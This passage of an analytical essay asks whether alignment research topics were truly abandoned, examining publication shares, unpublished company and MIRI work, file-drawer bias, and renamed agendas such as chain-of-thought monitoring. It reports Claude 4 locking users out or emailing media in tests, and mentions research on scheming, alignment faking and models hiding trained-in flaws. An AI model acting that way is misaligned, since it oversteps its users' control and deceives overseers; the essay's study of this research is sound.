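Someone could accept these calculations and still say that researchers abandoned agent foundations in the sense that matters. Between 2020 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus rose by 1,248, and agent foundations accounted for two of that increase. Many people took up safety research, and almost none of them published on this topic. If a topic attracts nobody new, work on it will eventually end when its last specialists retire, even if nobody decided to leave.

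This is a reasonable worry about recruitment, but people can't abandon a problem they never worked on. Suppose six people each wrote one paper on agent foundations in 2020, and all six did so again in 2025, along with two newcomers. Suppose also that the number of papers on other topics rose from 28 to 1,274. The share of papers on agent foundations would fall from 17.6% to 0.6%, even though nobody had left the topic.

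This may not be what happened, because the counts would be the same if all six had left and eight newcomers had replaced them. Telling these cases apart would require following individual authors over time.

It is also doubtful that most newcomers considered agent foundations and rejected it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* checked which safety papers had a connection to a list of safety organisations and funders. Five of nine did in 2019, but only 150 of 954 did in 2026, so most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety community. Many of these researchers probably already worked on language models and moved to a nearby safety problem, such as stopping users from tricking a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Their choice is weak evidence about whether agent foundations is worth pursuing.

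Those figures also show that a falling share does not mean abandonment. The share of safety papers connected to the listed organisations and funders fell from 56% to 16%, while the number of those papers grew thirtyfold. The 2019 percentage comes from only nine papers, but the growth is too large for that to matter. American researchers did not give up on the subject either, although their share almost certainly shrank. In ETO's *AI safety* figures, US output of safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while China's grew by 365% and India's by 1,481%.

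The point about retirement is better, but it depends on absolute numbers. A topic with eight active researchers can last indefinitely if one or two people join whenever someone leaves, however large the rest of the field becomes. If nobody joins, the count will eventually fall. A low share could make this more likely, for instance if universities stop hiring theorists because most students want to study language models. That would be a reason to expect researchers to abandon the topic later, but it wouldn't show that they already have.

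### When the share is the right measure

The share is the better measure of how a field divides its attention. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety was growing relative to ethics, and they used shares so that the growth of the conferences would not distort the answer. A funder who thinks theory should grow as fast as the rest of alignment research should also look at shares. For that funder, the fall from 17.6% to 0.6% matters even though the count did not fall.

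A rising count can also mislead such a funder, by suggesting a major shift in priorities. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the number of AI safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. But safety remained at about 2% of AI research, because the whole field was growing too.

Shares also cope better with incomplete data, as long as the gaps affect every topic equally. Suppose an index has so far included only half of a year's safety papers. A topic with 8 papers out of 1,282 would appear to have 4 out of 641, so its count would halve but its share would stay at 0.6%. In the ecologists' formula a count is pN, so the measured share is:

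s = (p_topic × N_topic) / (p_field × N_field)

The two detection probabilities cancel out only when they are equal. If the topic's papers are harder to find than other papers, for example because more of them appear on forums, the share falls whenever that gap widens, even if nobody changes what they work on.

A topic's share can even rise while researchers are leaving it. If a topic drops from 20 papers to 15 while its field drops from 200 to 100, its share rises from 10% to 15%, although it has lost a quarter of its output. Someone who wants to know whether researchers are leaving should therefore start with the count, and anyone who reports a share should also give the number of papers and say what it is a share of.

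## Research that AI companies do not publish

AI companies do not publish all of their finished safety research, and publication counts fall if they start publishing less of it. Current and former employees broadly agree that companies withhold some safety work, but they disagree about how much. Hardly any say whether the amount has changed for a particular topic.

### Why finished work stays inside

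Safety research at AI companies probably goes unpublished most often because writing a good paper takes a lot of time. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that draws partly on conversations with current and former employees, time pressure and a stream of small improvements likely account for most unpublished safety work. The post quotes a lead researcher at Anthropic as saying that people there are "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weigh the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it. The same thing happens outside companies. For example, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described a framework for reasoning about uncertain mathematical statements that Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had worked out but not yet written up.

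A technique that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, in which case a company may not want to share it with competitors. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful.

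Companies also worry about how a finding will look. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that it was much harder to publish a problem there without also publishing a solution. Disclosing a problem also risks bad publicity. In the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic disclosed that the model would sometimes lock users out of systems or email the media in test scenarios where those users did something seriously wrong. Anthropic described this behaviour as a concerning extreme, yet one commenter recalled many news articles vilifying Claude for it.

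Some results are dangerous to release, such as a working method for getting past the safeguards of a model already in use, which would help people misuse it. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability is fairly unproblematic to publish, while some work on robustness (keeping a model safe under attack or in unusual situations) could teach attackers how to defeat the defences. Secrecy can therefore lower the publication count for one topic without affecting the count for a related one.

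A company could also keep its research private to avoid adding text about AIs behaving badly to training data. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model trained on such text becomes more likely to behave that way. Turner suggests filtering the training data instead, and does not think pessimists should stop sharing their opinions.

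Employees have cited the effort of writing, commercial caution and fear of bad publicity as reasons for not publishing, based on their own experience. The training-data motive is only a conjecture about what companies might do. *On closed-door AI safety research* offers two more conjectures, that a company might save up safety techniques until stricter laws make them valuable, or hide a technique that it finds too expensive to use. To support the idea that companies hoard safety research, the post cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people at self-driving car companies and found that they treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The study makes hoarding by AI companies more plausible, but its evidence comes from another industry.

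### What employees say about OpenAI and Anthropic

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025. He wrote that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in an online discussion that "most of the x-risk relevant research done at openai is published". X-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

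Both statements can be true because they are about different work. Suppose OpenAI finishes 100 safety projects in a year, 90 on practical risks and 10 on existential ones, and publishes 30 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. Then 62 of the 100 projects stay unpublished, which fits French-Owen's remark, while 80% of the work on existential risk is published, which fits Gao's. Gao said that the unpublished work was mostly on practical risks. If that is right, secrecy at OpenAI is a better explanation for missing papers on content filters than for missing papers on whether a model might try to seize power.

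Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, disagreed with Gao more directly. On several projects, Adler had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, which Gao had never experienced. Gao then conceded that a researcher unusually willing to ignore incentives might not notice what stops other people, and that OpenAI had probably blocked some colleagues. The exchange makes it hard to claim that OpenAI never blocks this kind of paper, but neither of them estimated how often it does.

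Most of this testimony describes how open a company is, not whether it has become less open. The exception is the former policy researcher, who said that getting approval to publish took more and more steps over several years. This is direct evidence of a change, but it comes from one person and concerns policy papers. Another former employee recalled that OpenAI's Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. That team no longer exists, and the rules its former members would face now may be different.

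The accounts of Anthropic have changed less over time. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff said that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. The lead researcher whom the same author asked more recently gave much the same answer. Two conversations cannot rule out a change in policy, but they are not good evidence that secrecy explains a fall in Anthropic's papers.

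### Google DeepMind's stricter rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

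Some papers were never published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions some that contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind responded that it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

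This is much better evidence than a general impression of secrecy, because several people described specific rules and the company partly confirmed their account. But the rules cover AI research as a whole, and their effect on an alignment topic depends on whether its papers count as strategic. A new way to train Gemini to follow instructions probably would, while a theorem about idealised agents probably wouldn't. The embargo only delays a paper, but a paper is never published if the company refuses permission or if researchers stop asking because the process is tiresome.

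The commercial pressure was still there in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the news site Semafor that some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He called this a shame but understandable. He gave no figures and did not single out safety.

A month earlier, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) had reported that the AI industry was withholding key information. The report was based on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what companies disclose about their models. The index shows a general move towards secrecy but provides little evidence of how many safety papers go unpublished.

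### MIRI's decision to stop publishing most results

MIRI, which had no product to protect, gave the clearest statement of a nondisclosure policy. Under the policy it announced in November 2018, MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives several reasons. The staff were in a hurry and wanted to spend their time on research instead of explaining it. They thought half-finished ideas would be of little use to outsiders. They also feared that a better understanding of alignment might help others build more powerful AI, and some said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where nobody had to worry about that risk.

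MIRI expected its policy of publishing less to make it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and persuade donors that the work deserved support. An organisation that was quietly winding down would have had little reason to accept these drawbacks.

MIRI's effort was growing. It spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, compared with a budget of $2.1 million for 2017. Spending rose faster than research did, because some of the money went on recruitment workshops, higher salaries and about $300,000 for a new office. But MIRI also added three research staff.

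Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's work on agent foundations, also provided a rough measure of how the policy affected what outsiders saw. He had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five areas, and he later scored the published work against those predictions. A score of 1 meant limited progress and a 3 meant modest progress.

| Research area | Predicted | Score for published work |
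|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can safely hand tasks to another agent | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an agent's parts working towards its goals | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI warned that the scores did not reflect its overall progress, because it had kept a larger share of its research private than Garrabrant expected when he made the predictions. The scores alone suggest disappointing progress in three of the five areas, and progress may indeed have been disappointing. MIRI then stopped making such predictions because it could not predict what it would disclose in 2019. The scores are one researcher's judgements, not paper counts, and MIRI still released dozens of posts in 2018. They therefore show how secrecy can distort the public record, but not how many papers it removed.

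In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Some of the staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the work. MIRI spent slightly over $7.4 million that year, more than three times its 2017 budget, although that included relocation costs due to the pandemic.

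The closed project took up much of MIRI's time for more than three years but produced few papers. The publication count therefore understated the work while it was under way, and could not fall much when the project's leaders gave up on it. Over the same period MIRI continued to publish some agent foundations work, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new mathematical account of how to divide a situation into an agent and its environment. But MIRI described its public work as unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Outsiders could learn that the closed project had failed only because Soares announced it.

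### What counts of company papers leave out

Even the research that companies do publish is hard to count. Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three. They found 80 papers, of which 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 were about interpretability and none were about AI control.

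Delaney and colleagues warn that leaving out unpublished research, and research that companies share in forms other than papers, is "potentially a significant limitation". They tried to compensate by asking whether each company had a reason to do each kind of work, such as a better reputation, compliance with regulations or a more useful product. This is sensible, because hidden work is more likely where a company would benefit from it. They named three areas, including model organisms, where papers were scarce and they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much stronger.

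Their search also missed published papers. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research commented that the study had left out about half of that team's output for the period. Delaney and colleagues replied that the missing papers didn't have the right words in their titles and weren't linked on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would be unfair to the other companies. The reader also pointed out that the study had counted some of Anthropic's short interpretability updates but not comparable DeepMind blog posts. The study counted the updates because Anthropic's website called them papers, so a company could change its count by relabelling its posts.

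None of the 80 papers counted was about AI control, but by 2025 Arb Research listed a control team at Anthropic and a team at Google DeepMind whose work included control. The companies may have taken up the topic after July 2024, or their researchers may already have been working on it without publishing. The count cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it would have been a poor reason to think the companies had no interest in control.

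A later count shows how a company can appear to lose interest in safety when it publishes that work elsewhere. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list, then used a language model to classify each item as safety or not from its title alone. The share of Anthropic's posts about safety fell steadily, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data. But a commenter noticed that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke accepted that the analysis needed a second version. Nobody can tell how much of the fall would remain until someone adds the missing posts for each year.

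Secrecy can also raise safety's share of a company's publications. Another commenter observed that the companies keep most of their research on improving language models private. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others, then withholds 60 of the others. Safety rises from 20% to 50% of its publications without anyone doing more safety research. Secrecy can also distort comparisons between companies and universities, such as the one in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. If companies release a smaller fraction of their results than universities do, such a comparison makes companies look less active than they are.

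Work also moves out of papers and into system cards, as much of OpenAI's has, and the finding about Claude 4 contacting the media first appeared in a system card too. A company might test a new model for five dangerous abilities and publish a paper on each. The next year it might release three models, run all five tests on each, and put the results in three system cards. The number of tests would triple from 5 to 15, while the number of papers would drop from 5 to zero. Even a search that included system cards would find only three documents. This comparison exaggerates the growth in research, because some of the testing is routine and repeating a test is not the same as inventing a better one, but the company has plainly not abandoned the topic.

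Companies can do far more work on a topic than the number of listed papers suggests. One example is iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by adjusting its training. Arb Research loosely estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on it, mostly at companies, but lists 18 outputs for the topic's two main branches.

### Failed experiments

Fewer papers can appear on a topic because its experiments stop finding effects. Researchers publish the studies that find an effect and leave the others in a drawer, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the file-drawer problem in 1979. In the extreme case he imagined, journals would contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% would stay in the drawers.

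*Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments that a single American research programme had approved and run, including those that never led to a paper. About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, but only about 20% of those that found no effect. This was mainly because the researchers never wrote up about 65% of the experiments that found no effect, not because journals rejected them. Several researchers explained that they saw no chance of publishing these results.

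If the same rates held in alignment research, which nobody has shown, they could have a large effect on publication counts. Suppose a topic's researchers run 20 experiments a year. In the first year, 15 give strong results and 5 find nothing, and 9 of the strong results and 1 of the null results become papers, for a total of 10. In a later year, 5 give strong results and 15 find nothing, and 3 of each become papers, for a total of 6. The count has fallen by 40%, although the researchers ran the same number of experiments.

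Researchers who are still testing an idea have not abandoned it, and one good result could lead them to publish more again. Repeated failures may well lead them to abandon the topic eventually, in which case the fall in papers would have been an early sign of trouble.

Alignment researchers do sometimes publish failures. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler pieces, and said in the report's title that it was making them a lower priority. The report is far more informative than a gap in the publication record because it identifies the method, the team and the reason. It also shows that the team was moving away from one tool while continuing to work on interpretability.

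Nobody can calculate how many failed experiments AI companies leave unpublished, because there is no public list of the experiments they start. Franco and colleagues could measure how many studies went unpublished in their sample only because they had a list of the studies that had been started.

### Can hidden work excuse any decline?

Someone who thinks researchers have abandoned a topic could object that appealing to secret research makes the claim impossible to test, because any papers would show that the topic is active and a lack of papers would be taken as a sign of hidden work. This objection is fair when people cite secrecy without further evidence. Secrecy can explain a new fall in publications only if the company has started withholding a larger share of its research, and there are other ways to test the explanation.

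One way to test whether company secrecy explains a fall in publications is to count how many of the earlier papers came from companies. Suppose a topic used to have 50 papers a year, 10 from companies and 40 from elsewhere, and now has 20. Even if the companies have stopped publishing completely, they account for only 10 of the 30 missing papers. Secrecy could explain the other 20 only if the researchers who would have written them had moved to companies or secretive nonprofits, which can usually be checked.

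For many topics, companies withholding their research could lower the publication count only slightly. Of the 2,328 safety papers that the tracker counted at three large machine learning conferences, at most 232 (10%) had authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. If all three companies had published nothing, the total would have fallen by no more than a tenth. The effect could be larger for a topic that companies dominate, such as training methods for very large models.

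Unpublished research also needs staff, and outsiders can see signs of that. MIRI kept most of its results private after 2018, but it was visibly hiring researchers, running workshops to find more and moving to a bigger office. A claim to be working hard on a topic is much less believable from an organisation with no team, vacancies or budget for it.

Team lists are a good first source because they show which areas a company has assigned people to. Arb Research names 13 safety teams at Anthropic, with a leader for most of them, and similar groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a team's area may be much broader than the topic in question, so an interpretability team could drop one method entirely and keep its name.

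Job advertisements can be more specific, since they often describe the work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated in November 2026. Someone could search it to see whether advertisements that mention a topic stopped when the papers did. The company probably still wants the work done if the advertisements continue, but if they stop, it may have either given up the topic or filled the posts.

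System cards show what a company still tests. If papers on a certain kind of evaluation disappear but every new card reports results from it, the company is still doing the work and reporting it elsewhere. A topic's absence from the cards is weaker evidence that work has stopped, because cards describe finished models and seldom cover theory or early experiments. Absence is therefore meaningful evidence for dangerous-capability tests but almost none for decision theory.

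Later publication can show that a company kept working on a topic, but only if the work succeeds. Papers under a six-month embargo should start to appear after six months. If a company is said to have worked on a topic in secret for five years and has published nothing on it in that time, the claim becomes hard to believe. It could still be true, because MIRI spent years on a closed project and then had little reason to write up its failure.

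Staff can also say what they work on, and secrets in this field get out. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", and people at leading companies told Albergotti that researchers change employers so often that the work might as well be public. Hassabis thinks that secrecy does slow the exchange of ideas, so outsiders shouldn't expect to hear the details. But it is much harder for a company to hide whether anyone there still works on a topic than to hide a result. If several people who recently left the company say that nobody there works on it, and the team lists and vacancies are consistent with that, hidden research is no longer a reasonable explanation for that company's missing papers.

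## Research that continues under another name

Researchers can publish all their work on a topic and still seem to have dropped it if they stop using the terms that other people search for. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the 2023 forerunner of Arb Research's 2025 list, Gavin complained that alignment researchers had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". Gavin also recalled joining the field when people still called it "AGI safety", and wrote that they had since half-abandoned the name "AI safety" because others kept stretching its meaning.

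### Four ways a topic can lose its name

Sometimes the same people continue the same work under a new name. In 2023, Gavin used "prosaic alignment" for adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on examples and human ratings. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* changed this to "iterative alignment", on the grounds that people should be able to endorse the names others give their work. It estimated that at least 1,000 full-time equivalents worked on it, about the same as Gavin's estimate. Someone looking for an entry called "prosaic alignment" would have found one in 2023 and none in 2024, although the estimated workforce had not shrunk.

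Researchers rename their own work too. The 2024 list included a small agent foundations project under the name of its leader, Alex Altair. Altair suggested listing it as "Dovetail research" instead, so that people searching for it later would find it.

When a topic is absorbed into a larger one, the work continues as part of the larger topic. In 2023 Gavin listed two plans for using mathematical proof to keep AI systems safe, the Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems, and hoped that they would merge. By 2024 the list had one entry covering both, with leading researchers from each and an output called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. There is little reason for a joint paper's abstract to use either old name, so searches for those names can find fewer papers even if everyone is still working.

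A topic can also split into several, none of which keeps the old name. Shard theory is the idea that an agent's decisions come from many small learned influences, called shards, rather than one overall goal. It had its own entry in 2023, when about four people worked on it. The 2024 entry was called "(Descendents of) shard theory", and one of its outputs was gradient routing, a way of confining what a model learns to chosen parts of its network. In 2025 Arb Research listed the gradient routing paper under unlearning, which means removing knowledge or abilities from a model. Alex Turner, one of the two people named in the 2023 shard theory entry, appeared in the 2025 entries on training prompts and on how stories about AI affect the models trained on them. A search for "shard theory" would probably miss most of this later work.

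Splitting a topic distorts a count more when the count excludes small clusters. Klavans and Boyack left out any cluster with fewer than 50 documents. If a topic with 60 papers splits into three clusters of 20, a map with that cutoff omits all 60.

The sociologist Robert Merton described a fourth process, called obliteration by incorporation. An idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing its source, and eventually many of them don't know the source. Hardly anyone who uses calculus cites Newton or Leibniz. This has partly happened to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed for safety. RLHF is now such a routine step in building a chatbot that researchers who use it may not mention it in the abstract, let alone cite the early papers.

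The 2024 list similarly notes that parts of AI safety had become mainstream, which made it hard to find the people who did not post on the usual forums. Its example is a conference paper that cited only the leading AI companies.

Following citations can recover a renamed topic, but it doesn't help much with incorporation, which lowers citation counts as well as keyword counts. Incorporation is also weaker evidence of continuing research than the other three processes, because it shows that an idea survived but not that anyone still works on the problem behind it. For example, an engineer who runs RLHF as a routine step is not necessarily studying how to learn from human judgements.

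### The AI winters

Artificial intelligence is the best-known precedent. Its funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, periods now called AI winters. Funders had come to associate the name with broken promises, so many researchers avoided it and described their work as machine learning, pattern recognition, knowledge-based systems or informatics. Counting only papers with "artificial intelligence" in the title would therefore overstate the decline in research.

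Some of the decline was real, however, because companies closed and people left. The replacement labels also covered more than renamed AI work. "Machine learning" had been in use since the 1950s, and some of the people working under that name came from statistics and had never thought of themselves as AI researchers. Adding every machine learning paper to the AI count would therefore overcorrect.

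Alignment researchers may face the opposite temptation. Gavin warned in 2023 that the word "alignment" had come to attract money and goodwill, and expected people to misuse it. If researchers label 50 papers a year on other topics as alignment while the word is fashionable, and stop when the fashion changes, the annual count of alignment papers falls by 50 even though nobody has stopped doing alignment research.

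### From externalised reasoning oversight to chain-of-thought monitoring

The clearest case in alignment is research on chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. On 3 August 2022, Tamera Lanham posted a proposal on LessWrong called "externalized reasoning oversight", which was to make a language model write out its reasoning so that people or other programs could check it. In July 2023 Lanham followed this with *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post presenting two Anthropic papers on whether the written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer. Gavin's list that year had an entry for externalised reasoning oversight at Anthropic, which listed Lanham and Ansh Radhakrishnan, with those two papers as outputs.

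*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the agenda only as one of two "agendas without public outputs this year", but it also has an active entry on "faithful CoT" (chain of thought), which names Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. He aimed to keep the written reasoning informative enough for people to see most misalignment in it. The compilers estimated that one full-time equivalent was working on this, and they listed one output. Read alone, the first listing suggests that Anthropic tried the idea and dropped it.

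A year later, Arb Research listed an agenda called chain-of-thought monitoring, with the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time staff, 17 outputs, and funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Gavin summarised the older agenda as using "the reasoning itself as a channel for oversight". Arb Research describes the newer one as supervising a model's written reasoning to detect misalignment, scheming or deception. Both address the same problem, but their recommended methods differ in one important way. Gavin's summary included penalising models in training for dangerous-looking reasoning, whereas Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that training the reasoning text directly might make it a less faithful record of how the model decides. They still want to oversee models by reading their reasoning.

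Arb Research does not list Lanham or Radhakrishnan under the newer agenda, and neither is among the 41 people who wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Five of those 41 were at Anthropic, including Ethan Perez. In 2023 Gavin had named Perez under a different entry, a collaboration with New York University on getting models to be truthful when people can't check their answers. That collaboration produced *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and others, and Turpin is on the 2025 list for chain-of-thought monitoring. The newer agenda therefore continues work from at least two of the 2023 entries, so it absorbed earlier agendas more than it simply renamed one.

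Korbak and colleagues cite Lanham's and Turpin's 2023 papers as ways to test whether written reasoning is faithful. They also propose using a test from Lanham's paper, which alters a model's reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

The older phrase is also still in use. Korbak and colleagues use "externalized reasoning property" to name their central premise that, on hard enough tasks, today's models have to reason in text, which people can normally understand. A full-text search for "externalized reasoning" would therefore find their paper, but a title search would not. The post *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* uses the older word in its title and discusses how to preserve reasoning that people can monitor.

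Counting under the old name gives two outputs in 2023 and none in 2024. Counting by problem, and including Turpin's paper, gives three in 2023, one in 2024 and 17 in 2025. The 17 is somewhat high, because two of the items, both by Bowen Baker and colleagues, appear to be a paper and a post about the same study, and Arb Research also lists another of the papers under AI control. The 2025 compilers also searched more thoroughly, but their list had less than three times as many links as the previous year's, so this can't account for most of the rise from one to 17.

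Research on the topic grew a great deal, but it is less clear what happened inside Anthropic in 2024. The company may have paused the work, continued it without publishing, or moved its people to something else. The evidence that the wider community kept working on the problem does not show that the original team never stopped.

### Debate and iterated amplification

Debate and iterated amplification are both proposals for what researchers now call scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by dividing them among copies of an AI system, and the developers train the next system to imitate the result.

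Research on debate is easy to trace. Gavin named Geoffrey Irving for it in 2023, and in 2024 the compilers named Jonah Brown-Cohen among others. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving published *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which has "scalable oversight protocol" in its subtitle. Arb Research put that paper in a broad category for using existing models to align later ones, where five of the 12 outputs have "debate" in the title. Someone who counted only the headings in that part of the list could think debate had vanished, even though a search of the titles would find it.

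There is less evidence that work on amplification continued. A closely related method, recursive reward modelling, trains AI assistants to help people judge the work of other AI systems. Both Gavin and the 2024 compilers wrote that it was "supposedly not dead" because OpenAI planned to use it as a tool, but such a plan is weak evidence that anybody is working on the method. There is slightly better evidence from Ought, a nonprofit that had studied how to break reasoning into checkable steps. Gavin reported that most of its former staff had moved to a new organisation, Elicit, which still aimed to supervise how a system reaches an answer as well as the answer itself.

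The 2024 compilers also wondered whether o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was "the revenge of factored cognition". Factored cognition is the practice of dividing a question into parts, and amplification depends on it. o1 uses a similar method, working through problems step by step, but it does so to answer them better, whereas amplification was meant to let people supervise answers they could not check.

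### Mesa-optimisation, goal misgeneralisation and scheming

These three related terms have different meanings. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A scheming model hides its aims from people so that it can act on those aims.

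All three belong to a broader worry that training may give an AI system the wrong goals, which has not gone away. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists "goals misgeneralize out of distribution" among the problems that more than a dozen agendas might help with, but hardly any of those agendas have the phrase in their names. Some of the same people also work on the newer agendas. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimisation, was by 2024 among the names listed for Anthropic's work on deliberately provoking bad behaviour in models. The outputs listed with that work include studies of models that hide a trained-in flaw and of models that only pretend to be aligned.

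One could reasonably say, though, that researchers have mostly moved away from the narrower question of internal search, but it would be wrong to say that they have lost interest in AI systems with unintended goals. The 2024 list has one small agenda on what optimisation is and how to detect it, with an estimated one to ten full-time equivalents. If somebody proved that language models never search for ways to achieve an objective, researchers on mesa-optimisation would have little to study in those models. Goal misgeneralisation would be unaffected, because that problem doesn't depend on how a model chooses its actions.

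### Does learning from human feedback continue value learning?

Value learning means getting an AI system to learn what people value, because nobody can write it all down. There are good arguments both for and against calling RLHF the same topic under a new name.

RLHF arguably continues value learning, because both take an AI system's goal from people's behaviour or judgements. Gavin and the 2024 compilers both describe RLHF as an "industrialised" form of reward learning, the branch of value learning that infers a numerical goal from what people do. Anca Dragan appears on the 2025 list under both assistance games, a theoretical account of AI systems that are unsure what people want, and post-training, the stage at which companies use RLHF. Results from reward learning also apply to RLHF. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which the 2024 compilers listed under reward learning,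 concerns learned goals that fit their training data closely but still lead to bad behaviour when a system pursues them, a problem that anyone using RLHF also has.

The argument that RLHF replaced value learning is that value learning was supposed to deal with people who make mistakes, change their minds or can't foresee the consequences of what they approve, while RLHF takes people's ratings of a model's answers more or less as they come. According to the 2024 compilers, relying on such training requires assuming that tuning a model towards what people want will also keep it from doing what they don't want. This assumption leaves out much of what made value learning hard. Grietzer and Jha, whom the compilers cite, treat teaching an AI system a human utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) as a separate problem from getting it to do a specified task well.

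RLHF seems better described as a replacement for work on the original, ambitious problem than as a continuation of it. If RLHF had taken that problem over, a separate group would have little left to do, yet Arb Research still lists five outputs on assistance games in 2025, with Stuart Russell among the names. RLHF does continue work on the more modest problem of getting a usable training signal from people, and it has been very successful there.

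A count of value learning papers depends heavily on whether it includes work on human feedback. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers from companies for 2022 to mid-2024, and 31 of them were about improving human feedback. If those 31 count as value learning, it was the companies' biggest safety topic, but a search that leaves them out might find almost no value learning work at the same companies.

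### Following citations instead of words

Grouping papers by who cites whom is one way to follow a topic when its name changes. Klavans and Boyack explain that the results depend heavily on the grouping method.

Co-citation analysis groups two papers together if later papers often cite both. An analyst can build clusters, called research fronts, from each year's citations and match one year's fronts to the next year's by how many papers they share. In an earlier study that Klavans and Boyack report, about 44% of fronts had no match in the next period and so "died". If every front faced that risk in each period, only about one in 18 would last through five periods.

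Scientists are unlikely to abandon a problem within a year, since most grants last several years. But a computer program that tracks research by its citations can make it look as if they have. Suppose a group's papers in one year mostly cite papers A, B, C and D together. The next year the group is still working on the same problem, but its papers cite D, E, F and G because newer results have come out. The two clusters share only one paper out of seven, so a program that requires more overlap records the end of one research front and the start of another.

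Requiring less overlap doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier study, lower thresholds quickly merged the fronts into one giant cluster, while higher thresholds left no continuing threads.

Direct citation links each paper to the papers it cites. When analysts apply it to a period of ten years or more, most of the resulting topics last for many years, and few start or end. A paper from this year can link to one from eight years ago even if they share no vocabulary, so a new name alone does not end a topic.

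Some of that stability comes from the method. Klavans and Boyack wanted stable topics because users of their maps need to compare one year with another. When they updated their map from 2012 to 2015, they added new papers to the existing topics instead of rebuilding them. They also acknowledge that direct citation groups papers more by historical development than by similarity of meaning. A topic could therefore persist on such a map after its researchers had drifted to a different problem.

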